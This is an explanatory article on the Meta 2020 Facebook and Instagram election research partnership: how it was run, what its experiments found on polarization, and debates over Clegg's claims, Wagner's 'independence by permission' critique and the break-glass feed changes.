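# The Meta 2020 election research partnership and Brendan Nyhan's defense of its independence

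## How was Meta's 2020 election research partnership run?

The US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study examined how the two social networks affected Americans' political attitudes and behavior around the 2020 presidential election. Researchers at Meta, which owns both networks and was called Facebook, Inc. until 2021, ran it with 17 academics. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic team. For some of the studies, the partners changed consenting users' feeds, surveyed these users before and after the election, and compared them with users whose feeds were unchanged. For others, they analyzed aggregate data on all adult US users.

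The first four papers came out in July 2023 and prompted much debate about their findings, chiefly that changes to the feed had no measurable effect on political attitudes. People also argued about the terms of the partnership. The academics decided what the papers would say, but Meta paid for the study and held the data.

Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College who studies misinformation, is one of the 17. He led one of those four papers with Jaime Settle, Emily Thorson and Magdalena Wojcieszak, and co-authored the other three. He has also publicly defended this kind of work.

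### Why academics needed Meta's consent

In 2020, academics didn't need Facebook's permission to survey people about the site or pay volunteers to stop using it, but neither method shows what appears in a person's feed. People report their own media habits inaccurately, and web browsing records reveal little about what they see on social media. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) point out in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* that earlier studies therefore relied on Twitter, which only 23% of the public used, or on the small minority of Facebook users who described themselves as liberal or conservative on the site.

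It is even harder to establish cause and effect, because people with strong political views seek out news that agrees with them. A correlation between partisan feeds and partisan attitudes therefore does not show which produced the other. The standard solution is to assign people at random to different feeds and see whether their attitudes diverge, which requires the cooperation of whoever controls the ranking software. Academics who study drugs, tobacco or food can often generate their own data, but social media companies have exclusive access to theirs. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* (2026) treats this difference as peculiar to the social media industry.

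The companies had reasons to refuse to share data, among them users' privacy, trade secrets and the risk of bad publicity. King and Persily (2019), in *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*, describe the result as a standoff. A firm's employees and consultants could see everything but usually needed its approval to publish, and the outside academics who were free to publish lacked the data.

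### What Social Science One promised and delivered

Gary King, of Harvard, and Nathaniel Persily, of Stanford, worked out a remedy with Facebook in 2018, days after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their consent. The organization they founded, Social Science One, would give inside access to one group of scholars and the freedom to publish to another. A commission of senior academics would sign confidentiality agreements, see whatever it needed inside the company, and give up the right to publish from what it saw. The commission would then invite proposals from other academics, who would receive particular datasets and publish without the company's approval. Eight foundations, including the conservative Charles Koch Foundation and the Omidyar Network, would pay for the research. If Facebook broke its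 commitments, the commission had to say so publicly.

Facebook was slow to deliver the data it had promised. In August 2019 the foundations threatened to quit because the 83 scholars selected had received only part of it, according to Dawn's *Researchers studying Facebook's impact on democracy threaten to quit* (2019). An interim dataset from Social Science One covered about 32 million links and how often people had publicly shared each one. In December Social Science One's European Advisory Committee and the two co-chairs called that release extremely limited in scientific value and the situation "untenable". One of the signatories, Rebekah Tromble, was among the 17 academics on the election study less than a year later.

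The full dataset arrived in early 2020. King and Persily had expected the work to take two months, but it took twenty, most of them spent negotiating over privacy. Facebook sometimes argued that European data protection law and its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission barred academics from analyzing records of individuals, even with the identifying details removed. King and Persily disagreed, though they acknowledged that Facebook, not they, had had to pay a $5 billion fine. The two sides settled on differential privacy, a technique that adds calibrated random noise to the data and censors some values so that nobody can work out what any one person did. These changes make most conclusions drawn from the data less certain.

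Scholars eventually received statistics on 38 million links that people had publicly shared more than 100 times between January 2017 and July 2019, including what types of people had viewed and shared them. This was far more data than any internet company had given academics before. But scholars could not use it to find out how a feed affects its reader, because the noise hid individuals and small groups, and the dataset contained no experiment.

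### The terms of the election study

The partnership that Facebook (2020) announced at the end of August 2020 dealt with the privacy problem differently, by letting only the company's employees handle private data. Outside academics would design the studies together with the company's own researchers. King and Persily picked Stroud and Tucker, who already chaired committees at Social Science One, to lead the partnership. Stroud and Tucker then chose the other 15 academics, mostly specialists in American politics, communication and economics. Facebook says it did not take part in choosing them, but its researchers initiated the partnership with Stroud and Tucker, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023).

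Facebook also invited Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to observe the project as its rapporteur and report publicly on it. Wagner sat in on about 350 online meetings and later called the arrangement "independence by permission". Much of what outsiders know about how the project worked day to day comes from his interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

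Meta paid for the study, including the payments to participants, but the academics took no money from the company for their work on it. "It was crucial to our independence," Tucker told the Bloomberg reporter Kurt Wagner (2020), in *Facebook enlists researchers to study its impact on 2020 election*. This choice limited their access to data. Academics who work with a social media company often become temporary employees, which gives them access to the raw records of individual users. The 17 academics declined that status, so they never had those records on their own computers, as social scientists normally would.

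The academics had what the project called control rights. According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, they proposed and selected the research questions and designs, and Meta agreed to reject a design only on legal or privacy grounds or because it was not feasible. Wagner told Hendrix that early on, some of the academics wanted to invent new features and test whether they reduced polarization, but Meta would not agree to it. The experiments kept to simpler changes, such as switching people to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, or having them deactivate their accounts.

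The academics made the final decisions about analysis and writing, though Meta's researchers argued with them about methods and sometimes persuaded them. An academic was always the lead author, and Meta could not block a result.

### What the contract says

The academics signed the same contract as other independent researchers who use the company's data, and Social Science One posted it online. Facebook's *Research Data Agreement* is a standard form between the company and a university, with a line for the principal investigator's signature. Under its publication clause, researchers are expected to publish their results but must let Facebook see a draft at least 30 days beforehand. The company may use that time "solely to identify" confidential information or personal data that must be removed, so the clause gives it no grounds to object to a conclusion. After the review, the researchers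 have the right to publish.

The definition of confidential information is fairly broad. It covers nonpublic information about the company's products, policies, software and practices that Facebook designates as confidential, and all data the company supplies, whether or not it is marked. Researchers need written permission to disclose any of this.

Facebook has the most discretion over access to data. Researchers must file a request stating which data they want, who will see them, for what purpose and for how long. If Facebook denies the request, it will try to explain its concerns and suggest other data, but it can turn down a revised request "in its sole discretion". It may audit compliance and can suspend access without notice if researchers break the terms. Either side can end the agreement on 30 days' notice. The form does not cover who decides how to analyze the data. The control rights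 come from the election study's own terms, which the published papers restate.

### One study from idea to publication

Critics had long blamed social media "echo chambers" for polarization, and some had proposed that platforms show people less content from their own side. For Nyhan's paper, the team tested this proposal by reducing what participants saw from like-minded sources, meaning friends, pages and groups with the same political leaning as the participant. An experiment that increased such content might have been just as informative, but Nyhan and colleagues ruled it out on ethical grounds because earlier research had linked like-minded content to polarized attitudes.

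The design depended on Meta's tools. An internal Facebook classifier gave every user a score from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning), and the team scored pages and groups by the average score of their audiences. Facebook's ranking system then moved posts from like-minded sources lower in participants' feeds. A pre-test showed how far these posts could be demoted before some people's feeds became nearly empty.

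The team registered its hypotheses and planned analyses with an outside registry before any data were available. Pre-registration makes it hard to run dozens of analyses and report only the favorable ones, because readers can compare the paper with the plan. The plans stayed under embargo until publication.

The review board at NORC, the University of Chicago survey research institute that collected the survey data, reviewed the ethics of the whole project. The academics also went to the boards at their own universities, and a consulting firm, Ethical Resolve, advised on the designs. Under a stopping rule borrowed from clinical trials, the team would end the experiment before the election if certain measures of participants' welfare changed much more than expected.

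Recruitment began with a survey invitation at the top of Facebook feeds in August and September 2020. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that, for a companion experiment on reshared posts, the company showed the invitation to 14.6 million users and 193,880 of them (1.3%) consented. Nyhan's experiment had 28,296 eligible participants, of whom 23,377 completed at least one survey after the election and made up the final sample. They were mostly female, white and college-educated, and they used Facebook more than the average user, so the team weighted the attitude results to match the wider population of users.

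A random half of the participants had their feeds altered from September 24 to December 23, without being told which group they were in. All participants were invited to five surveys, two before the change and three during it. Meanwhile, Facebook logged what they saw and clicked on. The treatment ran on the company's production servers, and on November 2 and 3, the day before the election and election day, a technical fault briefly let more like-minded content back into the altered feeds.

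The academics and Meta's researchers worked on the analysis code together, and Meta's researchers handled the individual records. Wagner told Hendrix that there was a lot of code checking and that Meta staff would share a screen so the academics could see what happened when they tried an analysis differently. The academics received only aggregates for platform-wide figures, such as the share of all US users' feeds that came from like-minded sources. NORC arranged to match voter records to consenting participants through two outside companies, and Facebook promised never to possess the files.

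The draft then had to pass Meta's check for private and confidential material and a journal's peer review. Meanwhile, Meta's researchers were not supposed to share results inside the company, and its executives were to see the first four papers only a few weeks before publication. Nature published Nyhan's paper on July 27, 2023, with 30 authors from both sides of the partnership. Participants could withdraw their data until February 2023, when the team cut the link between survey answers and identities. Other scholars can now apply to a University of Michigan archive to use the de-identified data in a secure environment, either to check the findings or to do other research on elections.

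### The timetable

Design began in the spring of 2020, late for a study of a November election. When Wagner joined in June, he found the team rushing to finish the designs, register them and get ethics approval. Data collection began in August. After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, the partners added a sixth survey wave to the planned five, and collection continued through February.

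Facebook had expected the first papers in mid-2021 at the earliest, but they came out two years after that. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, put the planned total at 16 in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, the statement he issued with the first four. A few days later, Wagner put it at 17.

At least nine of the partnership's papers had appeared in journals by late 2026. After the first four, a paper on deactivating Facebook and Instagram accounts was published in May 2024, and one on how information and misinformation spread on Facebook was published that December. Three more followed in 2026. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reported an experiment on political ads. Another paper, listed in the *US 2020 Election Study* by NYU's Center for Social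 Media and Politics, measured the reach of deceptive online networks. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) came out at the end of July, almost six years after the experiment it describes. The NYU list also includes an April 2025 working paper on deactivation and users' emotional state.

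## Did the findings clear Meta, as Nick Clegg implied?

The findings cleared Meta of less than Clegg implied. In six experiments around the 2020 election, the partners altered people's feeds, or paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram, for six weeks to three months. None of the changes had a measurable effect on polarization. This is good evidence that some popular proposals for fixing social media would have achieved little in the short run, but much weaker evidence about how Facebook has affected American politics since it started in 2004.

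### What Clegg wrote

Clegg wrote that the experiments added to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization". Affective polarization is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other. He also wrote that there was little sign that these features meaningfully changed people's political attitudes or behavior, and that the findings challenged the common claim that resharing drives polarization.

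Clegg did hedge, calling the questions about social media's impact "not fully settled" and acknowledging that one of the papers had found considerable ideological segregation in the political news people saw.

The word "alone" makes Clegg's first claim hard to dispute, because hardly anyone thinks Facebook is the only cause of polarization. Critics writing in Just Security's *The Meta Studies* called the claim a straw man and cited a 2021 review that described social media as probably not the main driver of polarization but "often a key facilitator". His second claim, that there is little evidence of meaningful effects, is more ambitious and depends on what the experiments could detect.

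### The first four papers

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who leaked internal documents in 2021, had endorsed replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested this change on Facebook and Instagram. More than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number of Instagram users took part, according to CJR's *Meta let researchers study whether it stokes polarization. The results were polarizing* (2023).

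People with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends. After three months, their polarization and political knowledge had not changed significantly.

In a second experiment, the team removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, also for three months. Participants saw far fewer posts from untrustworthy sources, but they also saw less political news and ended up knowing less about current events. Polarization again did not measurably change, and Clegg based his remark about resharing on this result. But the team removed reshares only from participants' own feeds. Everyone else could go on resharing, so the experiment could not test whether the reshare button makes Facebook as a whole more divisive.

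In the third paper, which involved no experiment, Sandra González-Bailón, David Lazer and their co-authors analyzed aggregate data on 208 million US users. They compared the political news that people could have seen from their friends, pages and groups with what the algorithm showed them and what they then engaged with. Liberals and conservatives saw quite different news. AllSides' *Reducing 'Like-Minded' Facebook Content Does Not Reduce Polarization, Studies Find* reports that conservatives were more isolated and encountered far more misinformation. The team also found that this segregation increased after the algorithm ranked the posts, a finding that later became contentious.

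### Nyhan's experiment on like-minded sources

The fourth paper was the most direct test of the echo chamber theory. Nyhan and colleagues first measured how one-sided feeds were for all 231 million US adults who used Facebook each month. The median user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side. Extreme echo chambers were less common, with 20.6% of users getting more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Little of what people saw was explicitly political. Political posts made up 6.9% of the median user's feed, and news made up 6.7%.

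In the experiment, demoting like-minded sources cut their share of participants' feeds to 36.2%, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The average participant saw 92 posts a day from these sources instead of 143. Posts from sources on the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9% of the feed, which made up less than half of the difference. Posts from sources with no clear leaning made up the rest. Participants also saw slightly less uncivil language and fewer posts from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation. But they were more likely than the control group to react to, comment on or share the like-minded posts they did see.

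The team then compared the two groups on eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and beliefs about election misconduct, and found no measurable effect on any of them. Seven of the differences were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary). The eighth, on votes and views of the candidates, was 0.056 standard deviations toward more partisan choices, but was not statistically significant. The team could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight measures. It also found no significant effects in 272 comparisons within subgroups, such as people with strong ideologies or very one-sided feeds.

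Nyhan and his co-authors concluded that the findings "challenge popular narratives blaming social media echo chambers" for the problems of American democracy. That fairly strong statement gives Clegg some support. But their explanations for the null results leave Facebook's overall influence an open question. Facebook supplies only a small part of most people's information, and it is hard to change anyone's mind during a presidential race. Increasing like-minded content might polarize people more than reducing it depolarizes them. The experiment also could not measure the effects of years of earlier use, although people new to Facebook responded no differently from longtime users.

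### Leaving Facebook, and the Trump vote

In their most drastic experiment, the partners had people leave the platforms altogether. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week.

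People who left Facebook became less politically active, mostly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. They were worse at recognizing recent news events and possibly better at spotting false claims. Affective polarization was about 0.03 standard deviations lower among people who left Facebook or Instagram, but the difference was not statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of outcomes it tested. The team made this correction because testing many outcomes produces a few apparent effects by chance.

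The correction also determined how the team treated its estimate for votes. The team scored a vote for Donald Trump as 1, a vote for Joe Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. Leaving Facebook lowered the average score by 0.026, equivalent to 1.3% of Trump's voters switching to Biden. On its own, this result would count as statistically significant (P = 0.015). After the correction, the P value rose to 0.076, above the team's preset threshold of 0.05.

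Allcott and colleagues called the estimate "large enough to be meaningful in a close election", but they also urged caution, partly because participants' opinions of Trump had hardly moved. According to Hendrix and Barrett (2024), in *The Politics of Social Media Research*, Meta said that the study showed "little impact on key political attitudes, beliefs or behaviors". This fits most of the outcomes but leaves out an estimate that Allcott and colleagues thought worth discussing at length.

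The later advertising experiment is a reason not to put much weight on that estimate. In a study of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, Allcott and colleagues removed political ads from some participants' feeds for six weeks. They found no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarization or turnout. This may be partly because campaigns mostly advertised to their own supporters, and 46% of the presidential ads shown to the Facebook control group included a request for donations.

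But one comparison looked like an exception. Some Facebook users stopped seeing ads that campaigns had targeted with their own lists of people, but still saw other ads. The Trump vote score in this group was 0.027 higher, and the uncorrected P value (0.0069) was even lower than in the deactivation study. Yet removing all political ads had no such effect, and the team concluded that the difference was probably a fluke. The difference of 0.026 in the deactivation study could also be a fluke.

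### Removing untrustworthy sources

In the most recent paper, Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues reported an experiment that reduced the content people saw from untrustworthy sources by about 70% on both platforms. The reduction had no measurable effect on any of ten outcomes, including belief in false claims and trust in the media, even among people who had previously seen a lot of such content.

Untrustworthy sources supplied only 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, and 23% of users accounted for 80% of all exposure to them, according to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026). There was therefore little to remove for most participants. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, calculated that the average Facebook participant lost about three posts out of 250 a day. Rizoiu also noted, in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social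 media is rare* (2026), that a source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it twice, so falsehoods from other sources stayed in the feed.

### Why small effects could still add up

In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at Facebook and Twitter, put the effect of the feed changes in the first experiments at less than 0.03 standard deviations. Affective polarization in America had grown by 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years. But Cunningham estimated that the total effect of social media was probably 10 or 20 times larger than experiments like these would measure. The experiments changed individual feeds for only weeks, while the participants' friends and family used Facebook as before. Facebook had also already reduced the amount of partisan content in circulation. He thought the results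 were consistent even with social media having caused all of the growth in polarization.

An effect that matters a great deal over 20 years could be too small to detect in a three-month experiment. Affective polarization has risen by an average of 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, according to an estimate that Allcott and colleagues cite. If like-minded posts on Facebook were now causing all of that rise, three months of them would, by a rough calculation, add only about 0.005 standard deviations. The smallest effect on affective polarization that Nyhan's experiment could reliably detect was 0.019.

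Still, Cunningham doubted that social media was the main culprit. Polarization had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, and much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access. Cable television and talk radio also spread partisan content, and other countries with social media have not seen a similar rise. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026), a newer study from outside the partnership, combined surveys with records of people's online activity during the 2020 election and the COVID-19 pandemic. It found no significant link between using Facebook, Instagram, Twitter or YouTube and getting worse at telling true claims from false ones. These are better arguments for Meta than the null results of its own experiments, which could only detect effects that appeared within a few weeks.

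### Other limits of the experiments

The timing also made an effect harder to find. Wagner told Hendrix that an election is probably when a study is least likely to find a reduction in polarization, and that the experiments would ideally have begun in January 2019. Allcott, Gentzkow and two other co-authors ran an earlier study before the 2018 midterms and found that leaving Facebook reduced polarization on political issues by 0.10 standard deviations. The partnership's deactivation experiment found no such effect in 2020. One reason, according to the paper on that experiment, may be that a presidential campaign saturates people with politics from other sources.

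The participants were also volunteers. Of the 10.6 million Facebook users whom Meta invited to the deactivation study, only 52,821 agreed to take part and were willing to leave the site. The team weighted its results for characteristics such as party and education, but weighting can't correct for whatever else makes someone willing to give up Facebook for money.

The hardest limit to overcome is that the partners changed what individuals saw, while many worries about social media concern whole societies. David Garcia, of the University of Konstanz, told The Atlantic that polarization is "a collective phenomenon", according to CJR. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) describes one way feeds could affect a whole society, in which ranking systems reward certain messages, people who post learn what spreads, and the information available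 to everyone gradually changes.

Some evidence for this comes from the documents that Haugen leaked, in which Meta's researchers recorded complaints from European politicians that Facebook created a "structural incentive to engage in attack politics". If politicians campaign more aggressively because of Facebook, someone who leaves the site for six weeks is still affected by those campaigns. Matthew Gentzkow, who co-led the deactivation study, likewise told Hendrix and Barrett that no experiment of this kind can show what politics would look like if Facebook had never existed.

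### How the academics and Science responded to Clegg

Meta wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out, but Stroud and Tucker objected to it. Wagner told Hendrix that they did so "vociferously". Meta held the statement back until later. Stroud told The Wall Street Journal that the papers' conclusions "don't support all of those statements", and that Clegg's comment was "not the statement we would make". She and Tucker pointed out that the papers gave reasons why small changes late in a campaign might not shift anyone's outlook.

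Science, which had published three of the four papers, also disagreed with Clegg. Its representatives told The Wall Street Journal that Meta was overstating or mischaracterizing some of the findings. Wagner agreed with Science, saying that some of Clegg's claims went beyond both the papers and the wider research on social media and democracy.

The academics' summary had a different emphasis from Clegg's. The first finding in the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* is that algorithms are "extremely influential" in determining what people see. The summary's findings on attitudes cover only the three-month changes the team tested.

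Nyhan's comment to Science was also narrow. According to Just Security, he said the findings suggested that certain proposed fixes for social media might be less promising than some people had hoped. The experiments support that claim well, but it leaves open whether Facebook helped cause the problem.

### The "Wired to Split" cover

Meta had its own complaint about the headline Science gave the research, "Wired to Split". The company asked the journal to add a question mark because the headline implied that the matter was settled. Science replied that it considered its presentation fair.

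Solomon Messing argues in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* that Meta had a point. The headline rested mainly on González-Bailón and Lazer's finding that segregation increased after the algorithm ranked posts. Messing noticed that this was true only when the researchers grouped news by website, which treats every link to YouTube or Yahoo as the same, even though one video may appeal to the far left and another to the far right. When the team analyzed individual stories, segregation was on average the same before and after ranking. González-Bailón and Lazer's team had warned that grouping by website could understate segregation.

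Messing also looked at the supplementary results of the chronological-feed experiment. They showed that Facebook's ranking gave people less political content from like-minded sources than a chronological feed did, the opposite of what the headline suggested.

He had ties to both sides of the partnership. He had worked at Facebook until January 2020, where he advocated this kind of collaboration, and he later joined the NYU center that Tucker co-directs. But he criticized Meta as well as Science, and said Meta was wrong to claim that the research exonerated it. He argued that the experiments were too noisy to detect small effects that might compound over time, and that none of the papers examined the algorithms that recommend friends, pages and groups.

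In September 2024, the editors of *Science* raised a further doubt about the chronological-feed study. They wrote that emergency measures Meta took to calm its platforms around the election may have affected the results, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

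## What did Michael Wagner mean by "independence by permission"?

Wagner meant that the academics were free to do honest work, but only with the data and kinds of experiments that Meta chose to allow. He made the argument in "Independence by Permission", a commentary that Science published with the first papers in July 2023. He concluded that the studies were trustworthy but that future collaborations should not copy the arrangement behind them.

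### How Wagner reached his verdict

Wagner had to judge whether Meta had steered the academics toward work that made the company look good, whether the academics had kept to their own safeguards, and whether the project could serve as a model. Over three years he spent more than 500 hours in meetings, attending two days of them in person and the 350 or so held online. He did 41 interviews with people on the project, and also talked to former Meta employees, research funders and other academics. He could read emails, draft papers, journals' peer reviews and successive versions of the project's governing documents.

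That is a lot of evidence about how the two teams dealt with each other, but it is weaker evidence about what Meta's researchers knew and did not share, which Wagner admitted he could not find out.

In the favorable part of his verdict, quoted by Hendrix, Wagner said the team had done "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path breaking studies". The academics hired their own public relations team and refused to meet Meta's. Some of the academics were longtime critics of Facebook, a detail Wagner cut from the commentary for length. Some had also expected larger effects, such as reduced polarization among people who left the platforms, so they were hardly looking for null results.

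Wagner wrote that "independence by permission is not independent at all", according to Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023). He feared that companies would offer extraordinary data to a few chosen researchers, who would give up true independence to get it.

These two conclusions are compatible because a study can be trustworthy without being fully independent. It is trustworthy if the people who run it design it well and report it honestly. Independence also depends on who decides which studies they can run. Every paper from the partnership could be accurate and the overall findings could still be skewed, if Meta had ruled out the studies most likely to embarrass it. A less scrupulous company could also follow the same rules with worse results.

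### Money and raw data

In his commentary, Wagner listed conditions that research on social media would have to meet to be truly independent. One was that the company under study should not provide all the funding, which the project did not meet because Meta paid for it.

The academics refused to take Meta's money for themselves, which removed one conflict of interest, but Wagner told Hendrix that this was also a reason not to treat the project as a model. The academics could use their own institutions' resources to hire research assistants and a PR firm, which experts in many other countries could not afford to do. The project also included only scholars who already had a connection with Social Science One, and Wagner said one could argue that Meta had in effect vetted them in advance.

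Another condition was access to the raw data, which the academics did not have. This limited the questions they could ask and their ability to check the answers. Some of them wanted to read what people wrote in their posts, or to build their own classifiers to detect hateful language and coordinated fake activity. Meta was more reluctant to allow this than to share totals, such as how many people had liked a piece of misinformation. Wagner thought the company was worried about both privacy and bad publicity. The privacy concern had a real basis, because disguising the author of a post is much harder than hiding one person in a total.

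### What Meta's researchers did not volunteer

Wagner also thought that researchers must be able to learn how a platform works from people inside it. The project did better on this. The academics found out things they could not have learned without the partnership: what data Meta stores and for how long, how it organizes them, and how much work it takes to make them usable for social science.

Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer questions truthfully and precisely but were unlikely to volunteer more. If an academic asked for something specific and the answer was no, the Meta researcher might not mention that something similar was possible.

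Wagner saw one episode that fit this description. A team working on one of the Science papers wanted network data, which show how users are connected, but Meta would not provide these data for individuals. After Science accepted the paper, one of the academics said it would have been nice to have them. A Meta researcher replied that they could have done network data. When the academic objected that Meta had said no, the researcher explained that another team was using different kinds of network data.

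Wagner could not tell whether Meta's researchers had been less than forthcoming or the two sides had misunderstood each other. A misunderstanding is plausible, since the academics may have asked for individual connections, which Meta considered too sensitive, without knowing that a safer version existed. Even so, they lost an analysis they wanted because only Meta knew what was available.

When the teams discussed methods, Wagner saw Meta's researchers eagerly volunteer suggestions. The only possible signs he saw of them holding back concerned data. As a remedy, he proposed regulation to protect platforms' own researchers when they share data or talk openly about how their companies work.

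### Which papers came first, and which experiments never happened

Wagner's last major condition was that the academics be able to set the order of the work. Seventeen papers were planned, so the order would determine what the public heard first.

Meta's researchers told Wagner in interviews that they expected the experiments on users' feeds to show the smallest effects. They also recommended finishing those papers first. In an interview excerpted in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, Wagner said one could read this as an attempt to make sure the "big splash" would be that there were no large harmful effects, and so no need for new regulations.

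He also gave Hendrix several innocent explanations for the order of the papers. Experiments are easier to analyze than the project's other studies, and leading journals like them because they establish cause and effect. The academics also wanted to publish quickly, and they agreed to the order. Still, Wagner thought Meta had guided the decision. The team could have started with a comprehensive paper on how information moves around Facebook. That would have taken much longer, but the paper's lead author was an assistant professor who needed it for a tenure case.

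One of Wagner's explanations is too generous. He said the experiments didn't require the team to merge in survey data, but the attitude results in Nyhan's paper came from surveys. The evidence also doesn't fully fit the suspicion that Meta wanted to put its most favorable results first. The first four papers included the one on ideological segregation, which was not an experiment and was the least flattering to Meta. And the experiments on political ads and untrustworthy sources, which the team didn't publish until 2026, also found no measurable effects on attitudes.

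Meta's refusal to test newly invented features probably did more to limit what the project could discover. The null results don't show whether a new feature designed to reduce hostility would have worked.

There may have been no time to build one, because the team was already rushing to prepare much simpler experiments. But Wagner described a broad refusal to consider anything that would "create new engineering opportunities to change how Facebook worked", which suggests that lack of time was not the only reason.

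In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue that a company with the power to approve study designs can bias research without anyone behaving badly, because it can favor designs that are unlikely to detect harm. They also suspect a statistical double standard. In an earlier paper on the benefits of Facebook for well-being, Meta's researchers counted results as significant if the P value was below 0.1. By that standard, the deactivation study's estimate for the Trump vote would have been significant even after correction, with a P value of 0.076.

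This comparison is awkward for Meta, but it doesn't show that the company influenced the deactivation study. The academics had the final say on the analysis, and researchers normally apply a statistical correction when they test many outcomes.

### The emergency changes to Facebook's feed

In September 2024, a dispute arose over the chronological-feed experiment that was relevant to both parts of Wagner's verdict. Guess and colleagues had run the experiment from September 24 to December 23, 2020. Their control group kept Facebook's ranked feed, so comparing it with the group given a chronological feed should have shown the ranking's effect.

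But around the beginning of November, Meta introduced 63 temporary changes to the ranked feed, known as break-glass measures, to make untrustworthy election news less visible. The control group used a feed with these emergency changes for roughly the last seven of the experiment's thirteen weeks. Guess and colleagues did not report this in their paper.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, tried to work out how much the measures mattered. They combined the dataset of shared links that Social Science One had struggled to get from Facebook with outside ratings of more than a thousand news sources, and tracked how often Facebook users viewed articles from trustworthy and untrustworthy sources. The untrustworthy share of views fell by about 24% in the period from election day to early March 2021.

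Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. According to Bagchi and colleagues, the emergency measures might explain a considerable part of this gap. Readers could therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation.

The estimate of 24% is fairly uncertain. Guess and colleagues had defined untrustworthy content differently, as posts from anyone with two or more reports for misinformation, and the dates of the two studies only partly overlapped. A surge of false claims about the election may also have affected the figure. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* nevertheless states in its published abstract that it demonstrated a reduction in the control group's exposure. That claim is too strong, because the link data covered Facebook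 users in general and did not separate out the people in the experiment.

A rough calculation suggests that the gap would shrink but not disappear without the measures. If they had cut the untrustworthy share of the control group's feed by 24% for the entire experiment, the ranked feed without them would still have had a share about 22% lower than the chronological feed.

The polarization results cannot be corrected in a similar way. Facebook's normal ranking may have been more divisive than the emergency version, but the experiment could not have detected this once the measures began.

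The problem extends to the partnership's other experiments. Nyhan's test of like-minded sources ran on the same dates. Both groups in that test had ranked feeds, so the measures presumably affected both and the comparison was still fair, but it compared two versions of an unusually restrained Facebook. Rizoiu, writing for UTS, made the same objection to the experiment on untrustworthy sources, which in his view tested "extra cleaning on top of an already scrubbed platform".

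### Who knew about the changes

Guess and colleagues replied to the criticism in Science. They agreed that readers should not apply their results to algorithms that Facebook used at other times, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. But they stood by their conclusions and pointed out that the original paper included this warning.

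The warning was that the results might have differed if the researchers had compared Facebook's "status quo" ranking with something other than a chronological feed. Readers would not have guessed from this that the status quo had changed halfway through.

Nyhan was a co-author of the original paper, but Courthouse News attributes the reply to "the original authors" as a group and does not list who signed it, so the reply's wording is not good evidence of his personal view. He also had another stake in the argument, because Bagchi and colleagues cited *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a 2024 Nature article he co-wrote, as an example of scholars taking the experiment to mean that algorithms have little effect on exposure to problematic content.

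Meta told Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of Science, that it had been forthcoming about the emergency measures. Wagner told Thorp that Facebook had publicly acknowledged changing its algorithm, but that the researchers had not discussed the subject much. When Thorp asked whether the company should have been more open with them, Wagner said that the episode "doesn't do Facebook any favors" at a time when so many people were looking for things it had hidden.

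Both accounts could be true. Meta may have disclosed the measures without explaining how they would affect the experiment, and the academics may not have asked. This resembles the dispute over network data, except that here public information could have prompted the academics to ask. They share the blame for leaving the measures out of the paper.

Thorp decided the paper did not need a correction. Journals often publish such criticism as a comment below the paper, but Thorp wanted a more prominent warning and wrote an editorial, "Context matters in social media". "There's an election coming up, and we care about people citing this paper," Thorp told The Wall Street Journal, in a passage excerpted by Slashdot.

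An editorial was a reasonable compromise. Nobody had shown that the reported numbers were wrong, only that they described an unusual version of Facebook.

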